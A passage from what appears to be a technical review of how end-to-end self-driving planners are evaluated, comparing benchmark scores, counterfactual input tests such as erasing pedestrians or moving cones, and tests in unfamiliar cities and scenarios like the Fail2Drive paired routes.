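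Published scores for four planners show how much benchmarks can disagree. The first column comes from Cao and colleagues' March 2026 leaderboard, and the second comes from eight-second BridgeSim drives based on the same navhard test set.

| Planner | navhard, extended PDM Score | BridgeSim driving score |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 54.5 | 42.8 |
| RAP | 39.6 | 52.1 |
| LTFv6 | 31.9 | 26.3 |
| Latent TransFuser | 25.1 | 50.1 |

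Spearman's ρ for these four planners is exactly 0, but four is too small a sample to establish that the tests are unrelated. The BridgeSim figures also come from planners that were run without any adjustment for the unfamiliar images. Still, the results show that a large lead in a two-stage test can disappear in a closed-loop test with much the same scenes.

DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 provide a closer comparison because they share a basic design. DiffusionDriveV2 uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve its open-loop score, and it scores higher than the original on NAVSIM. But its driving score in BridgeSim is 29.8, compared with 43.3 for the original, and it also does worse than the original when the traffic reacts.

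Among existing planners, a high PDM Score may accompany good closed-loop driving because both reflect accurate perception and sensible planning. But training a planner specifically to raise its PDM Score can increase the score without improving those abilities. Wang and colleagues likewise caution that their correlation between progress and Driving Score does not show that increasing a planner's progress would improve its Driving Score.

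### From simulation to the road

The correlations so far compare one artificial test with another. A high correlation with closed-loop simulation is useful evidence about real driving only if the simulation predicts what happens on the road. Cao and colleagues say they have not shown this for NAVSIM v2, and Guo and colleagues list the lack of closed-loop tests on real roads among iPad's limitations.

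A study by Waymo from 2025 gives some reason for optimism about open-loop measures. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failure rates both fall predictably as developers increase the computing power used for training. The failure rate follows a power law:

η(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + K

Here C is the amount of computing power, a and b are fitted constants (b is negative if failures decrease as C grows), and K is the rate that remains however large C becomes. Within one family of models, a developer could therefore use the open-loop loss to estimate how much a larger model would reduce closed-loop failures.

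Wang and colleagues add that the relation does not hold across different designs. It also need not hold for other changes within a family, such as adding past motion to the inputs. A predictable failure rate in closed-loop tests is not evidence about public roads unless somebody compares the two.

Comparing planners' simulated and real performance is expensive because serious mistakes are so rare that measuring them takes a lot of driving. Suppose one planner makes a serious mistake every 1,000 kilometres and another every 1,300. In 10,000 kilometres each, they would make about 10 and 8 mistakes, but each count could easily vary by about 3 by chance. That difference is too small to show reliably which planner is better. Researchers would need far more driving than that to correlate simulated and real performance across eight planners, and some of it would have to be with planners they expect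 to be unsafe.

Human recordings allow an easier check, since a safe human drive should score high in a realistic simulator. On nuPlan, the human's path scored 94 when other vehicles repeated their recorded motion, but only 80 when they followed IDM. Dauner and colleagues attribute some of the lost points to the controller, which occasionally drifts off the path. The controller is the same in both versions, so the further loss of 14 points must come from the IDM vehicles, which did not adjust to the human as the real drivers had.

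Neither replayed nor IDM traffic is realistic once a planner departs from the recording. Replayed vehicles behave too aggressively because they ignore the ego vehicle, while IDM vehicles are too passive. Objects may also suddenly appear in front of the planner if it reaches a place sooner than the human driver did.

Cao and colleagues suggest combining simulation with road tests. Engineers could run a planner on a limited number of real stretches of road, simulate the same stretches, and then simulate many more. They could use the paired results to tell whether the real stretches were unusually easy or hard, and correct for that.

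Adding simulated results can make a real-world estimate more precise, and the gain depends on the correlation r between real and simulated results on the same stretch of road. With enough simulated stretches, the best correction reduces the variance of the real-world estimate to 1 − r² of its original value. That removes only a quarter of the variance if r is 0.5, but 81% if r is 0.9, in which case engineers would need about a fifth as much real driving for the same precision. To measure r for a simulator such as AlpaSim, they would have to run the same planner on real streets and in reconstructions of them, rather than rely on the correlation between two simulators.

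### Planners that share a shortcut

Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores would not show that any planner is causally robust. A correlation depends only on differences between planners, so it cannot reveal a fault they all share equally.

Suppose three planners score 84, 88 and 92 on NAVSIM, and would score 65, 75 and 85 in a closed-loop test if they used no shortcuts. But all three recognise stopping vehicles only by their brake lights, which lowers each planner's closed-loop score by 20 points on routes with broken-down cars.

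| | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C | Correlation with NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | 84 | 88 | 92 | – |
| Closed loop, without the shortcut | 65 | 75 | 85 | 1 |
| Closed loop, with the shortcut | 45 | 55 | 65 | 1 |

Subtracting the same number from every score on one benchmark does not change its correlation with another, so a researcher who reported only the correlation would miss that the closed-loop scores are much worse.

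Planners probably share shortcuts because they are built and trained in similar ways. Those tested on NAVSIM mostly learn from the same recordings, and those tested on Bench2Drive mostly imitate the same automated expert. Many also use the same image networks and similar training losses. A cue that helps one planner match the recordings probably helps the others.

Other differences between planners can then make their rankings agree. As with CausalVAD, better perception could raise a planner's scores on every benchmark without removing a shortcut. The image networks in Wang and colleagues' eight planners range from the small ResNet-34 to the much larger ViT-L, so the planners with better networks could rank higher on every benchmark through better perception alone.

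Disagreement between rankings does not prove a shortcut either. For example, DrivoR ranks first of the four planners on navhard but third on BridgeSim, and several of the explanations for falling scores discussed earlier could account for that drop.

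## Tests that change the planner's inputs

A test on one planner and one scene can expose a shortcut even if other planners share it. Researchers run a trained planner on the scene, change a single input, run it again and compare the two plans. Nothing else differs, so the changed input must have caused any change in the plan. (If the planner uses random numbers, it needs the same ones both times.)

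### One relevant change and one irrelevant change

Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a stopped lorry in its lane, with a billboard beside the road. Removing the lorry should lengthen the planned trajectory, because the car no longer has to brake, but removing the billboard should not change it. A planner that slows a little for every object fails the billboard test, but one that ignores its surroundings passes, so the lorry test is needed to detect it.

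Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, turn both halves into scores. They run a planner on a real camera image that contains a pedestrian, and again after erasing the pedestrian. If the pedestrian requires no reaction, they calculate the planner's specificity:

SP = exp(−D / 0.5)

D is the average distance in metres between the two plans. A plan that does not change has a specificity of 1, and one that shifts by half a metre has a specificity of 0.37. If the plan made without the pedestrian would pass within a metre of where the pedestrian walks, hazard sensitivity is used instead. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much safer the plan becomes when the pedestrian is visible. A planner that ignored pedestrians would have a perfect specificity of 1 and a hazard sensitivity of 0.

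### Human labels of who matters

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of this kind, *CausalAgents*, which focused on irrelevant changes. They used Waymo recordings that list road users' positions instead of showing images. The models they tested predict the recording car's path, which is close to what an imitation-trained planner does.

Roelofs and colleagues asked five people to watch each scene and mark every road user who influenced the car, including doubtful cases. They counted a road user as relevant if any of the five marked it. Even so, only 13% were relevant on average. The researchers then deleted different groups of road users and measured how much each model's error changed. Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance from the recorded path to the closest of them.

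| Road users removed | Average change in error, up or down (m) |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 |
| Irrelevant ones, as many as there are relevant ones | 0.051 |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 |

Removing irrelevant road users reduced the error in 43% of scenes, so the change in each scene is measured by its size, regardless of direction. The average error of the MultiPath++ model rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, but its error in individual scenes changed by an average of 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across all the models, the relative change was between 25% and 38%.

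These percentages reflect a large change to the scenes, because removing all irrelevant road users takes away about 87% of the traffic. When the researchers removed equal numbers of each, removing relevant road users had nearly three times the effect of removing irrelevant ones, so the models distinguished between them to some extent. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that nearly empty scenes may have been rare in training. They also found cases where a model seemed to infer the course of the road from other vehicles, although it had a map. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced one model's average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres.

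The half of the test that removes relevant road users is less informative, because the recorded path may no longer be the right one without them. A change in error therefore shows that the model responded to the removal, but not that it responded correctly.

The labels have gaps too. In a queue of five cars, the labellers had to mark only the one directly in front of the ego vehicle, although braking by the first car would eventually make the ego vehicle brake too. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) criticise the neglect of such indirect causes. They also simulated crowds, which let them rerun a scene with some people missing. Removing more than two people together often changed the path of the person under study, even when removing each of them alone had no effect. Some of the changes that CausalAgents counts as errors may therefore be correct.

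Removing objects one at a time can instead make relevant objects seem irrelevant. If two pedestrians block the road, removing either one leaves the ego vehicle stopped, so neither seems to matter. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) solves this by adding each object alone to an empty scene. But that procedure would miss an oncoming car that matters only because a parked van forces the ego vehicle into the oncoming lane. Testing every combination of objects would catch both cases, but a scene with ten objects has 1,024 combinations.

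### Moving cones and turning the car

PlanT 2.0 is a planner for CARLA that receives a list of objects with their true positions, plus a simple overhead picture of the roads. It learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert. It scores well on Bench2Drive, with a Driving Score of 92.4 and a Success Rate of 83.8%, but the paper *PlanT 2.0* reports faults that these scores do little to reveal.

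The tests began with roadworks blocking the car's lane, which the planner normally steers around. When the roadworks were moved to the opposite lane, or to the right-hand side of the car's own lane, the planner still swerved as if its lane were blocked. When the cones were removed but the large warning sign was left in place, it did not react. The planner had apparently learned to make a particular swerve in response to cones, regardless of their position. The developers attribute this to the lack of variety in CARLA's obstacles.

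The planner also did not steer more sharply when the car was placed closer to the roadworks, and its path ran into them. PDM-Lite, which generated the training data, changes lanes in nearly the same way every time, so the planner had few sharper manoeuvres to copy.

In another test, a car waited behind an obstacle while oncoming traffic blocked the other lane. The developers turned the car on the spot and left the traffic as it was. In all four scenes, the planned speed jumped to normal driving once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees. PDM-Lite pulls out only when the road is clear, so in the training data a turned car nearly always meant a clear road. Like the dashboard light in the example by de Haan and colleagues, the car's angle is an effect of the expert's decision that the planner treats as a cause. Training on slightly shifted and rotated positions reduced the planner's reliance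 on the angle but did not remove it.

The planner also reacts to scripted CARLA events before they happen. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario, and the planner brakes before any of them moves. CARLA times the parked car's move by the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early delays it. The ego vehicle then gets closer to a parked car than it ever was in training. When the developers placed the ego vehicle less than six metres away, the planner chose to drive on at 36 km/h, which leads to a collision.

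Removing one misleading input can also lead a planner to rely on another. PlanT 2.0 does not receive its own speed, because it showed causal confusion in early trials with that input. But when the developers raised the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The planner seems to use the speed limit to estimate its own speed.

Since PlanT 2.0 receives true positions, poor recognition cannot explain any of these failures. There is little evidence of how often they occur, because several tests altered only one scene and the developers do not report failure rates. The developers' explanations are plausible but untested. They examined the training data but did not retrain the planner with, for example, roadworks in more varied places to see whether the unnecessary swerves disappeared.

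### Auditing the objects a planner relies on

Moving an object is harder when the planner receives camera images. In CADET, Guo and colleagues leave the images unchanged and intervene inside the network, after it has detected the surrounding road users. They blank out the query for one road user, rerun the planning stage and measure how much the plan changes. They then divide this change by the largest such change in the scene to get the road user's influence I, between 0 and 1.

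They then estimate whether the object could physically matter:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the network's confidence in the detection, π measures how much the object overlaps the car's corridor or soon will, τ rises towards 1 as a collision gets closer, and ω is a weight for the type of object. The estimate uses geometry and motion rather than correlations in the training data.

The combined score is high when the planner relies on something that should not matter:

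score = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain. The audit below covers single frames, so it omits this factor. Objects with ρ of at least 0.6 score 0, and the audit flags any object that scores above 0.5.

Guo and colleagues first tried this on 400 synthetic scenes with a mock planner. They programmed it to brake for real hazards, for mailboxes in all weather, and for billboards in sunshine. These are average values for some of the objects, with the score that follows from them:

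| Object | Influence I | Physical relevance ρ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the car's path | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Tree beside the road | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The billboard's average is low because the planner reacts to it only in sunshine. About 95% of the objects that the audit flagged were real shortcuts, and it found 89% of the shortcuts. When objects were flagged by influence alone, only 34% were real shortcuts, because real hazards also influence the planner. But the researchers wrote the planner and its two shortcuts, and both shortcuts involve objects away from the car's path, the kind that the physical estimate is designed to catch.

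#### Results on real recordings

Guo and colleagues then tested SparseDrive on 81 nuScenes frames. Removing a relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%. The ratio of 9.5 (calculated before rounding) suggests that SparseDrive relies mostly on relevant road users. Yet removing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as removing the average relevant one.

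That comparison is between the largest of many values and an average. One breakdown of the results includes only 64 relevant road users and more than 3,000 irrelevant ones, or about 40 per frame, and the largest of 40 values will usually be well above their mean. The sample is also tiny, with 81 frames covering about 40 seconds of driving in two scenes, so one unusual street could strongly affect the results.

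The physical estimate can also be wrong. Suppose the network detects a stopped lorry straight ahead with a confidence of 0.3. Even if π and ω are both 1, ρ is only 0.3. If the lorry is the most influential object in the scene, its score is 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, and the audit flags it as a shortcut.

This matters because Guo and colleagues also propose removing flagged objects while the car is driving. On the 81 frames, this removal raised the average L2 error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. In their conclusion, they call the error "unchanged" and take this as evidence that L2 error cannot measure causal robustness. But 0.07 metres is an increase of 8%, and planners on nuScenes are often ranked by smaller differences. The planner may have lost useful information along with the shortcuts, but the sample is too small to tell.

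Guo and colleagues' measure of stability, which records how little the plan changes when irrelevant objects are removed, rose only from 0.887 to 0.896. They acknowledge that even this overstates the benefit, because they used the same physical estimate to help choose which objects to remove as a repair and which to remove as a test. In the synthetic scenes, a crude filter that deleted everything with a low ρ got the maximum score of 1, since it left nothing for the test to remove. They therefore added a test that inserts a new irrelevant object. The filter still scored 0.99, but only by deleting 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had never relied on.

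CADET examines one detected road user at a time, so it would not find the junction shortcut or a planner's tendency to continue its own motion.

### The same past with a new destination

A planner that only continues its past motion is often called a copycat. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, test for this by keeping the first second of a Waymo recording and changing where the car should go. A program searches the lanes ahead for routes that go straight, turn or change lane, and places a goal on each at the same distance as the original goal. The planner then drives in closed loop and succeeds if it comes within two metres of the goal. Because the past motion is the same for every goal, a planner that only continues it cannot reach them all.

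This turned 3,888 scenarios into about 9,100. Zhou and colleagues compared MTR, an imitation-trained model that proposes six paths, with MTR-SAC, which adds reinforcement learning.

| Planner | Goals reached, original set | Goals reached, extended set | Collisions, extended set | Left the road, extended set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most probable path | 51% | 21% | 14% | 4% |
| MTR, path ending nearest the goal | – | 31% | 16% | 9% |
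| MTR-SAC | 58% | 50% | 22% | 27% |

MTR's fall from 51% to 21% is weak evidence of copying, because MTR never receives the goal as an input. The extended set appears to include the original scenarios. If so, MTR reached about 1,980 goals in the original set and 1,870 in the extended one, so it may have reached almost none of the new goals, as expected of a planner that is not given them. Choosing whichever of MTR's six paths is nearest the goal is fairer, but it helps only if one of them leads there.

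MTR-SAC does receive the goal, so its advantage could come from that information as much as from reinforcement learning. It also crashes and leaves the road more often. A better comparison would be to train two imitation planners with the goal as an input, give only one of them the car's past motion, and test both on the new goals. If the one with the past motion did worse, copying would be the likely reason.

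### Erasing pedestrians from camera images

Yang and colleagues applied their two scores to six published planners, including several trained on real recordings and one trained in CARLA. On nuScenes images, the planners' hazard sensitivity was between 0.00 and 0.10, while the human driver's path scored 0.57. The planners' specificity ranged from 0.44 to 0.84. Alpamayo 1.5 had the highest specificity but a hazard sensitivity of only 0.01, a pattern close to that of a planner that ignores pedestrians.

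They also used 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. The car was stationary in most of them, so they reran each scene with reported speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Yang and colleagues counted a response as genuine avoidance if adding the pedestrian moved the plan and increased the average clearance, each by at least half a metre. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) met both conditions.

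Some planners avoided pedestrians because they planned to travel only a short way. DiffusionDrive seldom came close to a pedestrian, but it planned to cover only half the distance that the human drivers did. A collision rate would make it look cautious around pedestrians, even though its plans were short whether or not it could see them. L2 error was equally uninformative, because erasing the pedestrian from the nuScenes images changed it by at most 0.07 metres for any planner.

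To test an irrelevant change, the researchers darkened the images to resemble night. This moved every planner's path two to four times as far as erasing the pedestrian did. Darkness is not completely irrelevant, since a careful driver might slow down, but three of the planners sped up, DiffusionDrive by 37%.

The avoidance figure may understate how well the planners use the images. Some planners also receive the car's recorded acceleration or past positions. If the human driver had already begun to brake for the pedestrian, these inputs still reflect that braking after the pedestrian is removed from the image, so a planner could brake in both versions.

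### When the altered input is unrealistic

If an altered input is unlike anything the planner could meet on the road, the planner's response gives little evidence about how it drives. The speed reading of 100 metres per second given to VAD and CausalVAD is an extreme case. CADET's blanked-out queries are also unnatural, because a real scene without a pedestrian does not contain an empty slot where the pedestrian used to be. This objection applies less to the ratio of 9.5 than to the individual percentages, because Guo and colleagues blanked out relevant and irrelevant road users in the same way.

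The objection applies less to the tests of PlanT 2.0, because roadworks do occur in the opposite lane on real roads. A car that has begun to pull out may well meet oncoming traffic, even if the expert never did.

For edited images, researchers can measure how much of a planner's response comes from the editing itself. Yang and colleagues pasted the same kind of artificial patch onto empty road. This moved the plans 5% to 17% as much as erasing a pedestrian did. They also ran a separate object detector, which found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of the images after erasure, and in about 90% after darkening.

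*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests planners that write out a reason before they plan, such as a pedestrian on the crossing, by erasing the object named in that reason from the camera images. Five people rated three erasing methods for realism and completeness. The best method, which also removes shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61 out of 5, and the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers then discarded any image that still showed a trace of the erased object, such as the red glow of a car's tail lights. They report each response relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, which distinguishes a planner that barely uses its cameras from one that ignores a particular object.

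A convincing image can still contradict the other inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes edits that turn a green light red or add a stop sign, while the car's past motion stays the same. A light can change at any moment, so a car approaching at full speed is consistent with either colour. But if the edit removes a pedestrian for whom the human driver was already braking, the car is slowing for no visible reason. The higher speeds in Yang and colleagues' test create a similar conflict, because the planner receives a speed of 8 metres per second with images from a stationary car. At the true speeds, only 53 cases required a reaction, and one response counted as avoidance. That rate is also 1.9%, but one case is too few to confirm it.

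Simulation avoids most of these conflicts. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes each object in turn from the scene in CARLA and measures how PlanT 2.0's driving changes. But this tests the planner only on CARLA's limited variety of streets and obstacles.

Unrealistic inputs also weaken one half of the test more than the other. If a plan changes after an irrelevant edit, the planner may be reacting to how unrealistic the edit looks. That is a poor explanation when the plan stays the same after a pedestrian is removed from the car's path, because a visible flaw in the image would normally make the plan change more, not less. The planner may have failed to recognise the pedestrian or had another reason to brake, but either way the pedestrian's presence made no difference to its plan.

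Yang and colleagues intend to replace some of their edited images with real pairs by using their own vehicle to record the same scene with and without a pedestrian.

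## Tests in places and situations absent from training

Driving planners need separate tests for new places, new objects or events, and new behaviour by other drivers, because a planner can cope with one and fail at another. For example, a planner that brakes for a stopped lorry on a street in its training data may not do so on a new street. It may also fail on the original street if the lorry is lying on its side or pulls out without giving way.

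### New towns and cities

CARLA benchmarks often use the same towns for training and testing. To see how much this helps, the developers of *PlanT 2.0* trained their planner with and without data from Town13, the large map used for CARLA's official validation routes. It scored 28.6 on those routes with Town13 in its training data and 13.4 without. (These are normalised Driving Scores. On long routes, the ordinary score can fall when a car gets further at the same rate of infractions, and the normalised version corrects for this.)

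PlanT 2.0 uses no camera images, so unfamiliar-looking buildings cannot explain the drop. The developers suggest that the second version scored lower because it had no training data from the town and because its data were less varied. Town13 had supplied almost 40% of the training samples, which the developers replaced with repeated samples from other towns. To separate the two causes, they could keep Town13 and remove an equally large share of the other samples. If the score then stayed near 28.6, unfamiliarity with the town would explain most of the drop.

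Results on nuScenes have a similar weakness because, as *CityGen* (2026) points out, the standard protocol uses scenes from both Boston and Singapore for training and for testing. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) instead trained the planner LAW in one city and tested it in the other, using several image encoders. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) did the same with VAD-tiny and SparseDrive. The table gives L2 errors in metres.

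| Planner | Trained and tested in Boston | Boston to Singapore | Trained and tested in Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAW, encoder pretrained on labelled photographs | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| LAW, large encoder pretrained on unlabelled photographs | 0.59 | 3.61 | 0.73 | 5.60 |
| LAW, small encoder pretrained on nuScenes images | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| VAD-tiny | – | 1.25 | – | 1.16 |
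| SparseDrive | – | 0.90 | – | 1.01 |

The error of 5.86 metres is about seven times the error on nuScenes from driving straight on at the current speed. Boston drives on the right and Singapore on the left, but this difference alone cannot explain such a large error, because a plan that drifted into the next lane would be about 3.5 metres off after three seconds, and less on average. With the second encoder, the planner also did worse in the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston. The abstract of a June 2026 revision of *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* no longer singles out the move from right-hand to left-hand traffic.

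Switching to the other side of the road need not be an obstacle for a planner. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a planner that learned by driving among copies of itself on maps of US cities. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, it scored 0.747 for realism, and a version whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. Both versions seem to follow whatever lanes the map contains.

Naeinian and colleagues measure how well a planner transfers to a new city by dividing its error there by its error in the training city. This ratio also depends on how difficult each city is. With the first encoder, a planner trained in Singapore and tested in Boston has a ratio of 1.28, but its error in Boston is 1.85 times that of the same design trained there (1.11 against 0.60). *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) likewise warns against comparing its realism scores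 across cities. A planner that performs badly in both cities can also have a ratio near 1. With one encoder, LAW's error was 3.69 metres in Singapore and 3.80 in Boston, a ratio of 1.03.

The encoder pretrained on nuScenes images gives the best result when the planner is trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, but nuScenes covers both cities. If the pretraining images included Singapore, the city was absent only from the training of the rest of the planner.

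Yasarla and colleagues also continued training the planners on data from the new city. This cut SparseDrive's error by more than a third, from 0.90 to 0.54 metres in Singapore and from 1.01 to 0.67 metres in Boston. VAD-tiny improved by only 0.05 metres in each city. Either less of its error comes from the change of city, or it needs more than this kind of retraining to adapt.

All of these errors are open-loop, and reducing them in a new city does not guarantee better driving there. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a planner on three of nuPlan's cities and tested it in the fourth. Its plans strayed less to the side (the open-loop measure), but its closed-loop driving got worse. In separate tests on Japanese maps, two other methods had low sideways errors partly because the car barely moved in their plans.

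#### German streets in closed loop

Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, tested planners in closed loop on 1,182 scenarios that they built from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco. The learned planners had trained only on nuPlan, and none received further training. All of them receive maps and true positions. These are their scores when other road users repeat their recorded motion:

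| Planner | Type | nuPlan | New cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.8 | 48.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, with rules | 92.9 | 36.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 |
| Human driver | – | 96.4 | 90.7 |

Canevaro and colleagues ask whether planners have learned general driving skills or memorised their training cities. The imitation planners' large drops are consistent with memorisation, but PDM-Closed, which was not trained on recordings, also lost 45 points. It avoided at-fault collisions as often as CaRL did (in 89% of scenarios) but made much less progress. The new scenarios are harder as well as unfamiliar, because they have many more pedestrians and cyclists, and some require the car to enter the oncoming lane to pass parked vehicles. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating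 the effects of road layout, crowding and local driving habits to future work.

They also had to change the scoring because the human drivers' score dropped to about 65 under nuPlan's usual limits, mostly because safe manoeuvres counted as violations. The new limits allow a car to go 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3. The choice of simulated traffic also greatly affects scores. PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0 when the other vehicles reacted to it.

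### Fail2Drive: the same street with one change

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 pairs of CARLA routes in Town13, with an average route length of 219 metres. The two routes in a pair share their location and traffic and differ only in the scenario. One has a standard CARLA scenario, or none, and the other has one of 17 new types. For example, an animal might cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or a parked car might stand at an odd angle.

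They tested seven learned planners and a rule-based expert, and averaged three runs for each.

| Planner | Success Rate, ordinary routes (%) | Success Rate, altered routes (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
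| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 |

The learned planners' Success Rates fell by an average of 22.8%, or 15 percentage points, on the altered routes. PlanT 2.0 was the best of them on the ordinary routes but did worse than TransFuser++ on the altered ones, even though PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects and TransFuser++ has to find them with a camera and a laser scanner.

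The size of the drop depends heavily on the kind of change. The next table shows the combined score (the harmonic mean of Driving Score and Success Rate) for the four best learned planners.

| What the altered route requires | Example | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar manoeuvre | Waiting at a completely blocked road | −53.6% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | Roadworks without the usual cones | −33.6% |
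| Slowing for an unfamiliar object | An animal crossing the road | −7.2% |
| Carrying on as normal | Roadworks in the opposite lane | −4.4% |

On the blocked roads, lorries, vans or hay bales cover every lane, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until they disappear. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one run, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in its path but still planned to continue at full speed. The standard CARLA scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can get past, so the planners had no examples of waiting for one to clear.

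A more extreme version puts a large wall across the road. In four of the five cases, the wall shows a photograph of a road. All four planners' combined scores fell from nearly perfect to zero. SimLingo, which uses a single camera and a language model, planned a path along the road in the photograph and identified a car in it. The photographs cannot fully explain the results, because one wall shows only bricks, TransFuser++'s laser scanner measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 receives no camera images.

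The roadworks scenarios show which objects make a planner swerve. When the cones were removed but the warning sign was left in place, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. This confirms in closed loop that it relies on the cones, as its developers had found by editing its inputs. TransFuser++ relied on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was removed.

Fail2Drive also tests the brake-light shortcut, with a lead car that brakes hard while its lights are off. This scenario belongs to the group that requires slowing for something unfamiliar, where scores fell by only 7.2% on average. Most of the planners therefore probably handled it, although the group's average could hide a failure in one scenario. In the same group, planners that detect objects were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles.

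#### Why pairs identify the cause

Suppose a planner scores s<sub>old</sub> on an established benchmark and s<sub>new</sub> on one with unfamiliar situations. Let s<sub>pair</sub> be its score on the new benchmark's routes with the unfamiliar element taken out. Then:

s<sub>new</sub> − s<sub>old</sub> = (s<sub>new</sub> − s<sub>pair</sub>) + (s<sub>pair</sub> − s<sub>old</sub>)

The first bracket is the effect of the unfamiliar element. The second contains every other difference between the benchmarks, such as harder roads or faster traffic. A comparison of two benchmarks gives only the sum, while matched pairs measure the first bracket by itself. Fail2Drive's Driving Scores, together with published ones from Bench2Drive, show how different the two can be:

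| Planner | Bench2Drive | Fail2Drive, ordinary | Fail2Drive, altered | Fall between benchmarks | Fall within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 59.9 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 35.4 | 0.2 |
| Orion | 77.8 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 26.6 | 1.8 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 73.3 | 19.1 | 14.5 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 82.6 | 71.7 | 13.4 | 10.9 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 8.8 | 7.9 |

TCP lost nearly all of those 35 points on Fail2Drive's ordinary routes, although the altered routes did lower its Success Rate by 7.7 points. PlanT 2.0 lost most of its points because of the alterations. Comparing only Bench2Drive with the altered routes would therefore wrongly suggest that the new situations affected TCP most.

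Pairing also helps when planners have had different amounts of training on the test streets. The standard version of PlanT 2.0 trained on Town13, which probably raises its scores on both halves of a pair. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of that advantage.

In a second test, Canevaro and colleagues kept nuPlan's scenarios but disturbed the car's steering and acceleration with random errors that each lasted about half a second. At the highest level of disturbance, PlanTF's score fell from 84 to 43 and CaRL's from 94 to 87. Since the streets and traffic were the same, the disturbance must have caused these drops, whereas the drop from nuPlan to Munich has no such clear explanation.

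#### What the pairs leave open

A pair shows which change caused a failure, but that change may have several parts. Routes with a blocked road or a wall are paired with an empty road, so the altered route is harder as well as less familiar. A planner that had never learned to stop for anything would also fail it. A closer match would have a familiar vehicle blocking the same spot, so that the car had to wait in both routes. The roadworks pairs are better matched because the car has to swerve in both routes. Replacing a pedestrian with a pig still changes size, shape and colour together.

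The expert is a version of PDM-Lite that Gerstenecker and colleagues extended to cover the new scenarios, and it uses exact information from the simulator. Its drop of 1.8% shows that a car can complete the routes, but is not evidence that rule-based planners generalise better. A fair comparison with the learned planners would use PDM-Lite as it was before the extension.

The researchers also chose the changes by hand, after earlier tests had shown that PlanT 2.0 relied on cones. The average of 22.8% depends on that choice and would have been smaller with more animals and fewer blocked roads, so it is not an estimate of how often planners would fail on real streets.

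One hundred pairs are too few to measure small effects. Suppose a planner failed 14 routes that it had completed in their ordinary form, and completed eight that it had previously failed. Its Success Rate would fall by 6 points, as Orion's did, with a standard error of about 4.7 points, so chance could explain the change. Each scenario type has only about six pairs.

CARLA's images are also artificial, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. The claim that it is necessary may be too strong for planners trained only on real images, because they may not recognise computer-generated objects.

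### Other drivers

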